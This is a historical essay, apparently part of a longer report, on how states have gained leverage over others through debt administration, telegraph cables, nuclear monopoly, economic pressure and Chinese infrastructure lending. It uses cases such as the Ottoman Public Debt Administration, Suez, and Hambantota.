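The Ottoman government took its first foreign loan in 1854, to fight the Crimean War, and by the early 1870s it was borrowing every year. In October 1875 it stopped paying part of the interest, and in 1876 it defaulted fully. British bondholders asked their government for help, but the Foreign Secretary, Lord Derby, told them that Britain never protected people who had chosen to lend to foreign states.

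Within three years the bondholders had changed that policy. *‘Impossible to provide an accurate estimate’* (Stolz, 2021) credits part of their success to the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, a London body that collected figures on foreign debts and used them to lobby. One of its council members put the Ottoman debt at £214.5 million, about ten times the state's yearly revenue, and argued that a loss that large obliged Britain to act. The corporation's experts admitted that no one could calculate the debt reliably. The bondholders were also lucky. The empire lost a war with Russia in 1878, and when the great powers met in Berlin to settle the peace, they agreed to negotiate on the creditors' behalf.

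The result, in December 1881, was the Ottoman Public Debt Administration. Most of its council members represented European bondholders, though most of its staff were Ottoman subjects. It collected about a quarter of the state's revenue and sent the money directly to the creditors' banks. By June 1914 the share had grown to about half. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the government then expected 28.2 million liras of revenue, of which about 14 million would go to the debt administration. That spring the government had also wanted to raise customs duties by four percentage points, but it needed the great powers' consent, and Britain and Germany would not agree without a deal on the Baghdad Railway.

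Even so, the empire kept more of its independence than Egypt did. The Globalist's *Turkey's Financial Crisis Circa 1850* (2002) attributes this to its size and to rivalry among the European powers, none of which would let another take all of it. Two revisionist historians whom Stolz discusses go further. Murat Birdal points out that the bondholders sometimes sided with Istanbul against European merchants' privileges, because they wanted a solvent state. Ali Coşkun Tunçer argues that the Ottoman government used the administration to borrow at lower interest rates. Both arguments have some merit, but the government had already lost a quarter of its taxes when it chose to cooperate, so the choice was not free. The best evidence of the independence it kept is that in the autumn of 1914 it abolished foreigners' legal privileges and then went to war against Britain and France, its main creditors.

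Investors valued foreign control. Mitchener and Weidenmier estimate that the extra interest investors demanded over British government bonds fell by about eight percentage points after a supersanction. The countries in their sample were in default nearly 47 percent of the time before a supersanction and almost none of the time afterwards. They admit that they cannot show what would have happened without intervention. Their figures also measure how reliably debtors paid investors in London, which is a poor guide to whether Egyptians or Turks were better off.

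### Britain's telegraph cables

Telegraph cables gave Britain power even over countries that owed it no money. In 1908 British firms owned 56.2 percent of the world's submarine telegraph cables, according to Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*, a chapter based on his book *The Invisible Weapon* (1991). Many foreign cables also passed through Britain or its colonies. The British government could therefore read, censor or stop other countries' telegrams, and it first did so during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902.

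France and Germany tried to build their own cable networks, but cables were expensive and British ships could cut them in a war. Britain was much less vulnerable because an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate it, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford. Early on 5 August 1914, a few hours after Britain declared war, the cable ship *Alert* dredged up and cut Germany's lines in the Channel. That ended almost all of Germany's cable communication with the outside world, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. Germans then had to send many messages by routes the British could tap. At British offices alone, 180 censors handled 50,000 messages a day. One intercept, the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, revealed that Germany had offered Mexico American territory, and helped bring the United States into the war.

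The cables gave Britain intelligence and a way to hurt an enemy, but they did not let it set any other country's policy. Its greatest success with them came from showing the Americans true information. Britain's use of the cables also gave rivals a reason to find other ways to communicate. *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2019) traces Germany's investment in radio largely to a fear of British cable control that began with censorship during the Boer War. France invested heavily in radio for the same reason. Britain hesitated because it had plenty of cables and was short of money after the First World War. By 1923 the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of high-powered long-distance radio stations, France had 3,150, and the whole British Empire had 700. Britain's dominance of world communications had lasted about 24 years after Britain first exploited it.

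### How Japan got out

Japan signed much the same treaties as China. Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, in 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. In 1858 the shogun's government made treaties with the United States, Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands that opened ports, exempted those countries' citizens from Japanese courts and fixed Japan's tariffs. The government knew what had happened to China and gave way without a war. Western warships bombarded two domains that resisted foreigners in 1863 and 1864, and in 1866 Japan accepted a tariff of about 5 percent on most imports.

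Samurai overthrew the shogun's government in 1868, partly because they blamed him for this humiliation. The new rulers abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and created a national land tax. They hired foreign engineers and teachers, and replaced them with Japanese as soon as they could. When a Japanese embassy raised treaty revision in the early 1870s, Western governments refused to put their citizens under Japanese law, so Japan wrote new legal codes on European models. Britain agreed in July 1894 to give up its courts in Japan from 1899, and the other powers followed. Japan regained full control of its tariff in 1911.

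The legal reforms and Britain's wish for a friend against Russia explain the first of these concessions better than military victory does, because Britain signed nine days before Japan's war with China began. Victory probably did help with the tariff. By 1911 Japan had beaten both China and Russia, and had been Britain's ally for nine years. Japan had also imposed an unequal treaty of its own on Korea as early as 1876.

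Egypt tried to industrialise before Japan did. In the 1820s and 1830s its ruler, Muhammad Ali, built cotton mills and arms factories and protected them with state monopolies. An Anglo-Ottoman treaty banned the monopolies in 1838, and in 1841 the European powers made him limit his army, the factories' main customer, to 18,000 men. Many of the factories were badly run, so historians dispute whether they would have survived without these restrictions.

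By the 1870s Egypt and Japan differed most in how much they owed. Egypt's debt in 1876 was about £91 million. Japan had borrowed £3.4 million in London in 1870 and 1873, then took no further foreign loan for more than twenty years, so foreign creditors never had a reason to supervise its treasury. Japan was also harder to divide. Khedive Tewfik sided with the British against his own army in 1882, whereas neither side in Japan's civil war of 1868 invited a foreign army in. Japan was luckier in its position, too. Egypt lay on Britain's route to India, and the Ottoman sultan could depose its ruler when other powers asked him to, while Japan lay on no such route and had no foreign overlord.

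Technology explains much of how these countries lost control, though more in some cases than in others. Its effect was most direct in China, where steamers carried British guns to a place the Qing had to hold, and in Japan, where the threat of force was enough. In Egypt and the Ottoman Empire it worked mostly through money, because industrial Britain and France had savings to lend and navies that could enforce repayment. But there would have been no commissions without the debts, and the Ottoman creditors might have gained nothing if the empire had not lost a war.

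The original technological gap explains much less about which countries escaped foreign control. China and Japan were both far behind in the 1850s and accepted similar terms, and China had arsenals as early as Japan did. But Japan also had a government that could tax the whole country and spend the money on industry and arms. It had willing suppliers too, and British yards built all six battleships with which it went to war against Russia in 1904. Japan's route is harder to follow when the leading country restricts sales of its advanced technology, as the United States now does with its best AI chips.

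## What did the United States gain from its nuclear monopoly and its postwar lead?

Japan had freed itself from its unequal treaties by 1911, but in 1945 it lost its independence. On 6 August the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb, and President Truman threatened to drop more unless Japan accepted the Allies' terms. Three days later the United States dropped a second bomb on Nagasaki, and the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. Japan surrendered within a week and was under an American-led occupation until 1952. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, doubt that anyone can establish whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to persuade the emperor, but they think the bombs played at least a significant part. Japan is the only country that has come under foreign rule with the help of nuclear weapons, and it was already losing the war badly when the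 United States used them.

### A monopoly with few bombs

The United States had few atomic weapons during its four-year monopoly. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) studies why countries without nuclear weapons stand up to countries that have them. Its chapter on the monopoly, *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, puts the American stockpile at 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

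Delivering the bombs was harder still. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach the Soviet Union. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and not one crew hit the target. Half of the 303 practice runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to have destroyed it.

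Stalin's best answer to the bomb was his army. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising, while the Americans had the equivalent of two divisions in Germany, both on occupation duty. A policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. American planners therefore expected to retreat first, then bomb Soviet industry with atomic weapons while the United States raised an army to retake Europe, much as it had just done against Germany. They did not expect the bombing to win the war by itself.

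The United States could destroy Soviet cities, but only slowly, and the Soviet Union could seize the region Washington most wanted to protect. American intelligence may have exaggerated Soviet strength, but Avey doubts the error was large enough to change this.

### Did the monopoly restrain Stalin?

Stalin's conduct in these years supports two opposite readings. One is that the American monopoly hardly mattered. He tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he challenged the United States directly by cutting the road, rail and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. The Americans, British and French were about to create a West German state and had announced a new currency for their occupation zones. Stalin hoped either to stop the new state or to make the Western position in the city untenable. If he had greatly feared the American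 bomb, he would have had good reason to wait for his own, which was about a year away.

Avey points to several occasions when Stalin held back. When Truman refused his request for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945, the Soviet military ordered its ships and planes to stay away from Hokkaido. In 1946 Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran and dropped a demand for control of the Turkish Straits. During the Berlin blockade, his forces did not seriously interfere with the Western airlift. They could have jammed its radars, but Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed the flights. Food and coal from the Soviet zone still reached West Berlin. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for a conference, and the Western powers went ahead with creating West Germany.

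Soviet leaders feared the atomic bomb more than they admitted. Stalin told an interviewer in 1946 that atomic bombs were "meant to frighten those with weak nerves". But the diplomat Andrei Gromyko remembered the General Staff worrying about what ten or fifteen bombs could do to Soviet cities.

This is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared American nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence that this fear shaped their decisions over Berlin. Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that they weighed an American nuclear response when making those decisions. Stalin also had other reasons to avoid a war, having just fought one that killed some 27 million of his people. The one American attempt at a nuclear signal, sending sixty B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948, made no visible difference. Those planes could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet leaders probably knew it.

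The historian David Holloway concludes, and Avey agrees, that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because it did not want to look weak. The record fits both conclusions. The bomb may well have helped to keep Soviet fighters away from the Berlin airlift, but it did not make Stalin give up Poland or East Germany. Truman later suggested that he had driven Soviet troops out of Iran by threatening to use the bomb, but *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) points out that he never made such a threat.

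The monopoly ended earlier than Washington expected. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan, and five days later an American plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris in its filters. According to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified records on the test, American intelligence had named mid-1953 as the most probable date. CIA analysts repeated that estimate on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test. Spying on the American project had saved the Soviets a year or two, so perfect secrecy would have prolonged the monopoly only until 1950 or 1951.

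The United States kept a large nuclear lead after its monopoly ended, but American officials did not think it gave them a decisive advantage. At the end of 1951 the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable weapons. NSC 68, a government report from April 1950, called for a huge military build-up. It rejected attacking first, partly because it estimated that atomic strikes alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that the Soviet army could still take most of Eurasia.

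### Why nuclear threats so often fail

Keeping Stalin away from Hokkaido was deterrence. To subordinate another country, a leading country would usually need compellence, the use of threats to make a state change what it is already doing. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), examines 210 attempts to do this by threatening force between 1918 and 2001. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

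Threats succeeded 16 percent of the time when the challenger had a nuclear monopoly over its target, and 33 percent of the time otherwise. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, against 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. Once the two political scientists allow for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is not statistically significant. The figures therefore show no visible benefit from owning the bomb, but they do not show that it weakens a threat. The first American threat they list after 1945 dates from 1961, so the figures do not cover the period when the United States had a worldwide monopoly. They also leave out threats made during wars, including those against Japan.

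They give three reasons why nuclear weapons are of little use for coercion. First, the weapons are bad at most of the tasks involved, such as taking territory or freeing hostages, and may destroy what the attacker wants. Second, using them would bring sanctions and isolation, and would encourage other countries to build their own. Third, the attacker's survival is rarely at stake, so few targets believe it would accept these consequences. Iran held American embassy staff hostage from 1979 to 1981 although it had no nuclear weapons and the United States had thousands.

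Downes and Glaser, writing in *Security Studies* in June 2026, think this goes too far. In their working paper, they point out that only 6 of the 50 threats by nuclear states in these data involved a nuclear threat. The other 44 can help test whether owning the bomb helps in the background, but not whether threatening to use it works. They find ten nuclear threats of this kind since 1945 and judge three successful: the one against Japan in 1945, the one against the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

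They also object that the targets of nuclear threats are a selected group. Governments that expect to lose often avoid the quarrel or give way early, so those still resisting when a nuclear threat arrives are unusually determined or unusually strong. A low success rate against them is therefore weak evidence of how frightening the weapon is. A big nuclear advantage should matter more when the threat is a surprise, because the target has had no chance to back down beforehand. Japan in 1945 is their clearest case, because its leaders did not know that the bomb existed.

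Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states' failures could be explained by their picking harder fights, but only 51 percent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for non-nuclear states. This check is useful, but it cannot reveal concessions that a frightened government made before anyone threatened it. Downes and Glaser doubt that there were many, since large ones would be easy to notice and they know of none. Kyle Beardsley adds in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) that stronger states may ask for more, in which case they could fail as often as weak ones and still get better terms.

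Even so, a monopoly that reliably produced obedience should have led to far more successes than this. A monopoly does not reliably keep the peace either. Avey cites a count of sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, almost as many as the nineteen in which neither side had the bomb. How far this carries over to AI depends on what AI can do. Sechser and Fuhrmann's first reason would not apply to a technology that could disable an army without wrecking the country.

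### The pound and the Suez Canal

The United States had more success coercing its friends. In July 1956 President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose largest shareholder was the British government. At the end of October, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt without consulting President Eisenhower, who wanted them to stop.

Britain had possessed its own atomic bomb since 1952 and its troops were winning, but the pound made it vulnerable. The government was committed to an exchange rate of $2.80 to the pound, so when investors sold pounds, it had to spend its dollar reserves buying them. It needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Washington would not support one until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. The Americans also held back emergency oil supplies, which Britain needed because the Egyptians had blocked the canal. Britain accepted a ceasefire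 on 6 November, a day after its first paratroopers landed. It lost about $280 million in reserves that month, roughly an eighth of the total. On 3 December it promised to withdraw, and a week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion in credit.

On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had also threatened Britain and France, in letters that hinted at a rocket attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann count this as a successful threat, although they call the effect of nuclear weapons ambiguous. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure, because the Soviets could not yet carry it out and scholars almost unanimously credit American economic pressure instead. France's response supports Downes and Glaser. France received much the same letter as Britain, but it had arranged IMF credit before the invasion, and its prime minister wanted to keep fighting.

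Britain was forced to make a large and humiliating concession, but it had not lost control of its foreign policy. In the 1960s it again needed American help to support the pound, yet Harold Wilson's government refused to send troops to Vietnam. France reacted by depending less on Washington. It tested its own bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966.

### Japan's memory chips

Thirty years after Suez, the United States won a concession from Japan, an ally that was ahead of it in the technology in dispute, computer memory chips. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, the main type of these chips, and Intel had given up making it. American chipmakers accused Japanese rivals of selling below cost and complained that Japan kept foreign chips out. The US government opened cases that could have ended in heavy duties.

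In September 1986 Japan signed the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement and promised to monitor the prices of its chip exports, including those to third countries. In a confidential side letter, it acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 percent of Japan's chip market within five years, about double their share at the time. The following April President Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese electronics.

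Japan sold nearly 40 percent of its exports to the United States and relied on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence. The United States openly threatened tariffs, and it is hard to say how much Japan's military dependence added to the pressure. But Japan also had leverage that it did not use. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara argued that American missiles depended on Japanese chips, and that Japan could change the military balance by selling the chips to the Soviet Union instead. A Japanese government was unlikely to try this while it depended on American protection.

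The agreement did less for American chipmakers than they had hoped. Foreign companies reached 20 percent of the Japanese chip market at the end of 1992, but most of the American companies that had left the DRAM business never returned, and much of the benefit went to Samsung in South Korea. Japan's deference did not last either. In 1994 its prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, refused President Clinton's request for numerical import targets in other industries, and the chip agreement expired two years later without a new target. American pressure had shaped one industry's trade for ten years, but it fell well short of controlling Japanese trade policy.

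Britain's nuclear weapons did not help it in the Suez crisis, nor did Japan's lead in memory chips help it in 1986, because Washington applied pressure where each country depended on the United States. Washington had less success in 1982, when it relied on technology. Reagan tried to stop Western European companies from using American turbine designs for a Soviet gas pipeline, but their governments told them to honour their contracts, and he lifted the ban in November. These disputes suggest that dependence on a protector, a lender or a market can matter more than who has the better technology, though three cases cannot establish a general rule. Still, the United States could serve as protector, lender and market partly because it had led the world in industry for decades.

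### A forecast from 1967

In 1967 the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber published *The American Challenge*, which became a bestseller across Europe. He warned that in fifteen years the world's third industrial power, after the United States and the Soviet Union, might be American industry in Europe rather than Europe. By his count, American companies already made 80 percent of Europe's computers and 95 percent of its integrated circuits. He attributed their success as much to management and education as to inventions, and thought Europe could stay independent only by forming something close to a federation.

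By 1982 this had not happened. French output per person had risen from roughly 70 to 80 percent of the American level, and Airbus, which European governments had backed since 1970, was competing with Boeing to sell airliners. By the end of the 1980s European companies had more invested in the United States than American companies had in Europe. Projects such as Airbus give some support to the idea that Europe escaped because it took the warning seriously, but it caught up without the federation he considered essential. American subsidiaries also helped by training European managers and engineers and showing local competitors what to copy.

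Servan-Schreiber was much closer to the truth about computers. The French, British and West German governments spent heavily on national champions, but none came close to matching IBM, and Europe still buys most of its cloud computing from American companies. The United States had already exploited Europe's dependence on American computers before his book came out. In the mid-1960s it refused to license the export of a Control Data supercomputer for France's nuclear weapons programme, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The United States now withholds its best AI chips from China in much the same way.

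## Do infrastructure loans give the lender control over the borrower?

Britain withdrew from Suez because it needed a loan that the United States could block. China now lends more to other governments than any other state does. Its banks have financed railways, dams and ports across Africa, Asia and Latin America, many under the Belt and Road Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in 2013. American officials have accused China of lending in order to control the borrowers. The White House adviser Peter Navarro attacked its "debt-trap financing", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave African and Latin American governments similar warnings (Carnegie Endowment 2019). If they are right, China has revived the method European creditors used to take over the revenues of Egypt and the Ottoman Empire.

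### From lending to collecting

Estimates of Chinese lending differ widely because researchers count different things. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts loans and grants from all kinds of Chinese state institutions to all kinds of borrowers, in rich and poor countries. The report, from AidData, a research lab at the College of William and Mary, puts the total at $2.2 trillion from 2000 to 2023, including $141 billion in 2023. Infrastructure's share of the lending has fallen from 75 percent to less than 25 percent. The largest recipient is the United States, with more than $200 billion, and nobody thinks these loans let China control American policy. A lender's influence depends less on the amount lent than on its size relative to the borrower's economy and on whether the borrower could get loans elsewhere.

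The Lowy Institute's *Peak repayment* (2025) covers only the public debt that developing countries report. By this count, new Chinese loans peaked at more than $50 billion in 2016 and have fallen to about $7 billion a year. Chinese loans typically allow three to five years before repayment of the principal begins, so repayments from the lending boom of the 2010s are coming due now. Developing countries had $35 billion in repayments and interest due to China in 2025, of which 75 of the poorest and most vulnerable owed $22 billion. In 2024 China took in $34 billion more from developing countries than it lent them. Researchers at Boston University put the gap much lower, at $3.9 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, according to Reuters' *Developing nations rack up $3.9 billion in net debt payments to China*. The true size is uncertain, but by both estimates developing countries pay China more than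 it lends them.

In 2016 China could bargain by offering governments loans for new projects such as railways, but now it can mostly offer more time to repay existing loans. The Lowy Institute's *China now favours frequent small grants as big project lending subsides* reports that Tonga obtained several deferrals, but China refused to move the final repayment date, so Tonga must now pay more each year. Debtors also have some power, since a lender that pushes too hard may provoke a default or lose a friendly government's support. But the Lowy Institute finds that many heavily indebted African governments avoid antagonising China because they hope for more loans, trade and investment.

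### What the contracts allow

Few outsiders had seen a Chinese loan contract until *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) published 100 of them. Chinese state-owned lenders signed these contracts with governments in 24 developing countries between 2000 and 2020, for a total of $36.6 billion. The paper compares them with 142 contracts from 28 other lenders for loans to Cameroon, the only developing country that had published all its contracts for foreign project loans.

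Three kinds of clause could give the lender power, one of which is the confidentiality clause. Every Chinese contract in the sample signed after 2014 contains or refers to a broad one, and most forbid the borrower from disclosing the terms unless the law requires it. Only 2 of the 142 comparison contracts have anything similar. Secrecy makes it hard for voters to object to a loan and for other creditors to find out who will get paid first.

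Another kind of clause puts the Chinese lender ahead of other creditors. Close to three quarters of the contracts keep the debt out of the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western governments that renegotiate debts together. A country struggling to repay then has to bargain with China separately. In 30 percent of the contracts, the borrower must also keep money in a special account from which the lender can recover missed payments.

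The third kind concerns policy. More than 90 percent of the contracts let the lender cancel the loan and demand immediate repayment if laws or policies change significantly in either country. All the China Development Bank contracts treat a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default. This is dangerous for the borrower when combined with cross-default clauses, which let one creditor demand repayment because the borrower has defaulted on another. If a government recognised Taiwan, China Development Bank could demand repayment, and if the government could not pay, its other lenders could call in their loans too.

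This has never happened, as far as anyone knows. The sample contains only eight contracts from China Development Bank, and most countries that have changed their position on Taiwan since 2000 have moved towards Beijing, so the bank has had little occasion to use the clause. The study did not systematically examine enforcement. Many of the terms differ only in degree from those of other lenders, and policy-change clauses are standard in commercial loans. They are more worrying here because the lender belongs to a government that might be in a dispute with the borrower. The contracts contain no open promise to hand over ports or mines. Anna Gelpern, a law professor at Georgetown, said in Devex's *How does China lend?* that there was no "smoking gun clause", and that the lender's bargaining power comes from the combination of terms.

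*How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, reached the same conclusion about ports. It identified 620 secured loans to public borrowers in 57 countries between 2000 and 2021. The loans were worth about $420 billion, almost half of China's public lending to developing and emerging economies. Chinese lenders rarely took infrastructure as security. They preferred cash, and bank accounts that they controlled secured 79 percent of the money.

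In a typical arrangement, a state oil company agrees to sell crude to a Chinese state company. The buyer pays into an account at a bank in China, which is often the lender. The bank can watch the balance, limit withdrawals and deduct whatever the borrower owes. More than 60 percent of the secured lending relied on income unrelated to the project being financed. Cocoa exports, for example, might secure a loan for a road. One account can back dozens of loans over fifteen or twenty years, and the exporting country cannot freely use the income until it has repaid them all. In 14 mostly poor commodity exporters, the balances in these accounts averaged more than 20 percent of what the government paid each year on all its foreign public debt.

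These accounts resemble the Ottoman Public Debt Administration more than a seized port would, because they take public income before the government can spend it. But they hold export earnings rather than taxes, and the creditors have no officials in the finance ministry. Although the accounts make repayment more certain and leave the government less to spend, they do not let China decide the rest of the budget.

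### Hambantota

Those who accuse China of setting debt traps nearly always cite Hambantota, a port on Sri Lanka's south coast. In December 2017 a Chinese state-owned company, China Merchants Port, took it over on a 99-year lease. The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney had introduced the phrase "debt-trap diplomacy" in January 2017. In *China's Creditor Imperialism* (2017), he called the handover proof of how well the method worked and compared it to European gunboat diplomacy. A press investigation, summarised in the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *How China Got Sri Lanka to Cough Up a Port*, also concluded that China had used Sri Lanka's debts to force it to give up the port.

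The idea for the Hambantota port predates China's involvement. It goes back at least to the father of Mahinda Rajapaksa, Sri Lanka's president from 2005 to 2015. The father represented the district in parliament until 1965. According to CSIS's *The Secret History of Hambantota*, the Canadian engineering firm SNC-Lavalin proposed the port to the government in 1999 and won Canadian public money to study it. Sri Lanka then asked the United States and India for finance. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs notes that both refused because they doubted the port would be profitable. China lent about $1.3 billion for the project.

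China was also not the main creditor when Sri Lanka ran short of dollars. Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri point out in a 2020 Chatham House paper that private lenders held three quarters of the government's foreign debt. They put the Chinese share of government debt at 9 percent in 2016, and repayments on the port loans at 3.3 percent of that year's foreign debt payments. South Asian Voices' *Why Sri Lanka’s Default Was Not Caused by China* puts the port's share at about 5 percent.

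The 2017 deal was a lease, not a foreclosure. China Merchants Port paid $973.7 million for 85 percent of a new company to run the port, and promised to invest another $146.3 million. Sri Lanka's ports authority kept legal ownership. China forgave none of the debt, which the Sri Lankan treasury took over from the ports authority. The government used the payment to rebuild its foreign reserves and repay other lenders. It had first looked for Japanese and Indian tenants, without success. According to Jones and Hameiri, the IMF pressed harder than any other creditor for a step like this; its 2016 rescue required Sri Lanka to cut the losses of five state companies, including the ports authority.

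Deborah Brautigam, a scholar of Chinese lending at Johns Hopkins University, and Meg Rithmire of Harvard reached much the same view in a 2021 article, published in Sri Lanka's *Daily FT* as *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' is a myth*. The critics are right about what caused the crisis and who sought the deal, but they understate two things. Jones and Hameiri's 9 percent figure leaves out loans to state companies, which borrowed heavily from China. Umesh Moramudali and Thilina Panduwawala included those loans and put China's share of public foreign debt at nearly 20 percent by the end of 2021. Jones and Hameiri also call the idea of a naval base at Hambantota clearly erroneous. No base has appeared, and the Sri Lankan navy guards the port. But the Chinese tracking ship *Yuan Wang 5* docked there in August 2022, after Sri Lanka had asked China to delay the visit because India objected.

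Sri Lanka was desperate for dollars, so China got a port that may be useful in a war, even though Sri Lanka owed most of its debt to other lenders. China did not get control of Sri Lanka's foreign policy. In January 2024 Sri Lanka banned all foreign research ships for a year, which mainly affected China. Chinese port finance follows a similar pattern elsewhere. Wooley, Thome and colleagues, in *Anchoring Global Ambitions* (2026), count $23.9 billion in such finance for 168 ports in 90 countries. They find that Beijing wants secure access for its trade more than ownership, though they do not rule out later naval use.

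### The Lao power grid

Laos is a harder case for the critics, because China was its main creditor and a Chinese company did gain control of essential infrastructure. Laos borrowed heavily to build dams and sell electricity to its neighbours, but built more than it could profitably use. China held about half of its foreign public debt. In September 2020, when its foreign reserves had fallen below $1 billion, the state electricity company gave China Southern Power Grid, a Chinese state company, a majority stake in a new firm to run the high-voltage network. The following March, the government granted the firm a 25-year concession that also covers electricity exports.

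The Lao government has also depended on China to defer its debt payments. China let it postpone close to $2 billion between 2020 and 2023, in an economy of roughly $15 billion. The deferrals spared Laos an open default but did not cancel the debt, so Laos had to keep asking for more time. By early 2025 it had still not turned to the IMF, which would have required a full account of what it owed. Private investors would lend only small sums at high rates.

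There is no good evidence that China lent the money in order to get the grid. Lao leaders chose to build the dams, and the grid needed investment that the bankrupt state company could not provide. The Lowy Institute names Laos among the countries where Chinese lending helped cause a debt crisis, but it sees limited evidence that Beijing planned such crises anywhere. A borrower can still lose control even if the lender did not plan it. A foreign state company will run a vital network for a generation, and the Lao government would find it very expensive to buy the network back. This is more than ordinary dependence. It would be subordination in energy policy if Beijing used the company to decide where Laos sold its power or at what price, but nothing made public so far suggests that Beijing has done so.

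### Recognition of Taiwan and votes at the UN

China's clearest political return on its money has been the diplomatic isolation of Taiwan. The Lowy Institute lists five countries that cut ties with Taiwan between 2018 and 2023: Burkina Faso, the Dominican Republic, Solomon Islands, Nicaragua and Honduras. Within 18 months of doing so, each announced new Chinese loans, often larger than any it had received from China before. Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, cut ties in January 2024. China then gave it a $73 million stadium and $19 million for its budget, a total of nearly $8,000 per inhabitant.

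These cases are only a list of countries that switched, with no comparison group, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. A small country that switches recognition to Beijing loses little apart from Taiwan's aid, and it can switch back. Nauru had dropped Taiwan once before, in 2002, and returned to it in 2005.

The statistical evidence links UN votes more closely to Chinese aid than to Chinese loans. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), Axel Dreher, Andreas Fuchs and colleagues divided Chinese state finance to Africa from 2000 to 2013 into aid in the strict sense, meaning grants and very cheap loans, and lending on more commercial terms. Foreign policy largely explained which countries got aid, while economic interests better explained the commercial lending that pays for most big infrastructure. From the African data, AidData estimated that a country that voted with China 10 percentage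 points more often in the UN General Assembly would receive about 86 percent more aid. This shows that China rewards governments that vote with it, but not that the rewards changed their votes.

### American aid and IMF loans

Research on American aid can use a better design, because ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, compared the aid that countries received while on the council with what the same countries received in other years. American aid rose by 59 percent and UN aid by 8 percent while a country held a seat. For a typical developing country, this meant an extra $16 million a year from the United States, or about $45 million in years with major diplomatic events. The extra aid began when a country joined the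 council and ended when it left, so long friendship or greater need cannot easily explain it.

The United States could punish a vote just as quickly. When Yemen voted against authorising war with Iraq in 1990, it cut off about $70 million in aid to the country. The prospect of losing aid had not stopped Yemen from voting that way. But using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002, Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele found that American aid did increase voting with the United States in the General Assembly, mainly when it came as budget support or as grants without conditions. Both powers seem to have bought votes more with grants than with loans.

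The IMF has more control over a borrower's policy than any Chinese contract gives the lender. It lends in instalments and can withhold the next one if a government misses targets for its deficit, currency or state companies. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, enough to veto major decisions that require 85 percent, but not ordinary loans. Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland examined up to 314 IMF loan programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Countries on the Security Council had about 30 percent fewer conditions on their loans than other countries, which suggests that the IMF's biggest shareholders go easier on governments whose votes they want.

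Such control is broad while it lasts, but a borrower can end it. Argentina paid off its IMF debt of nearly $10 billion in January 2006, partly because its president wanted to be free of the fund's advice. It later borrowed again, and its April 2025 loan was its twenty-third from the IMF. The fund has been involved in Argentine politics for most of the time since the first loan, but the policies it wanted have seldom lasted.

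The United States has also lent directly. In its 1995 rescue of Mexico, the proceeds of Mexican oil exports passed through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Chinese banks now use the same device. Gelpern and colleagues treat the Mexican case as a rare exception in modern lending between governments. Mexico repaid the loan in January 1997, three years early, and the arrangement ended.

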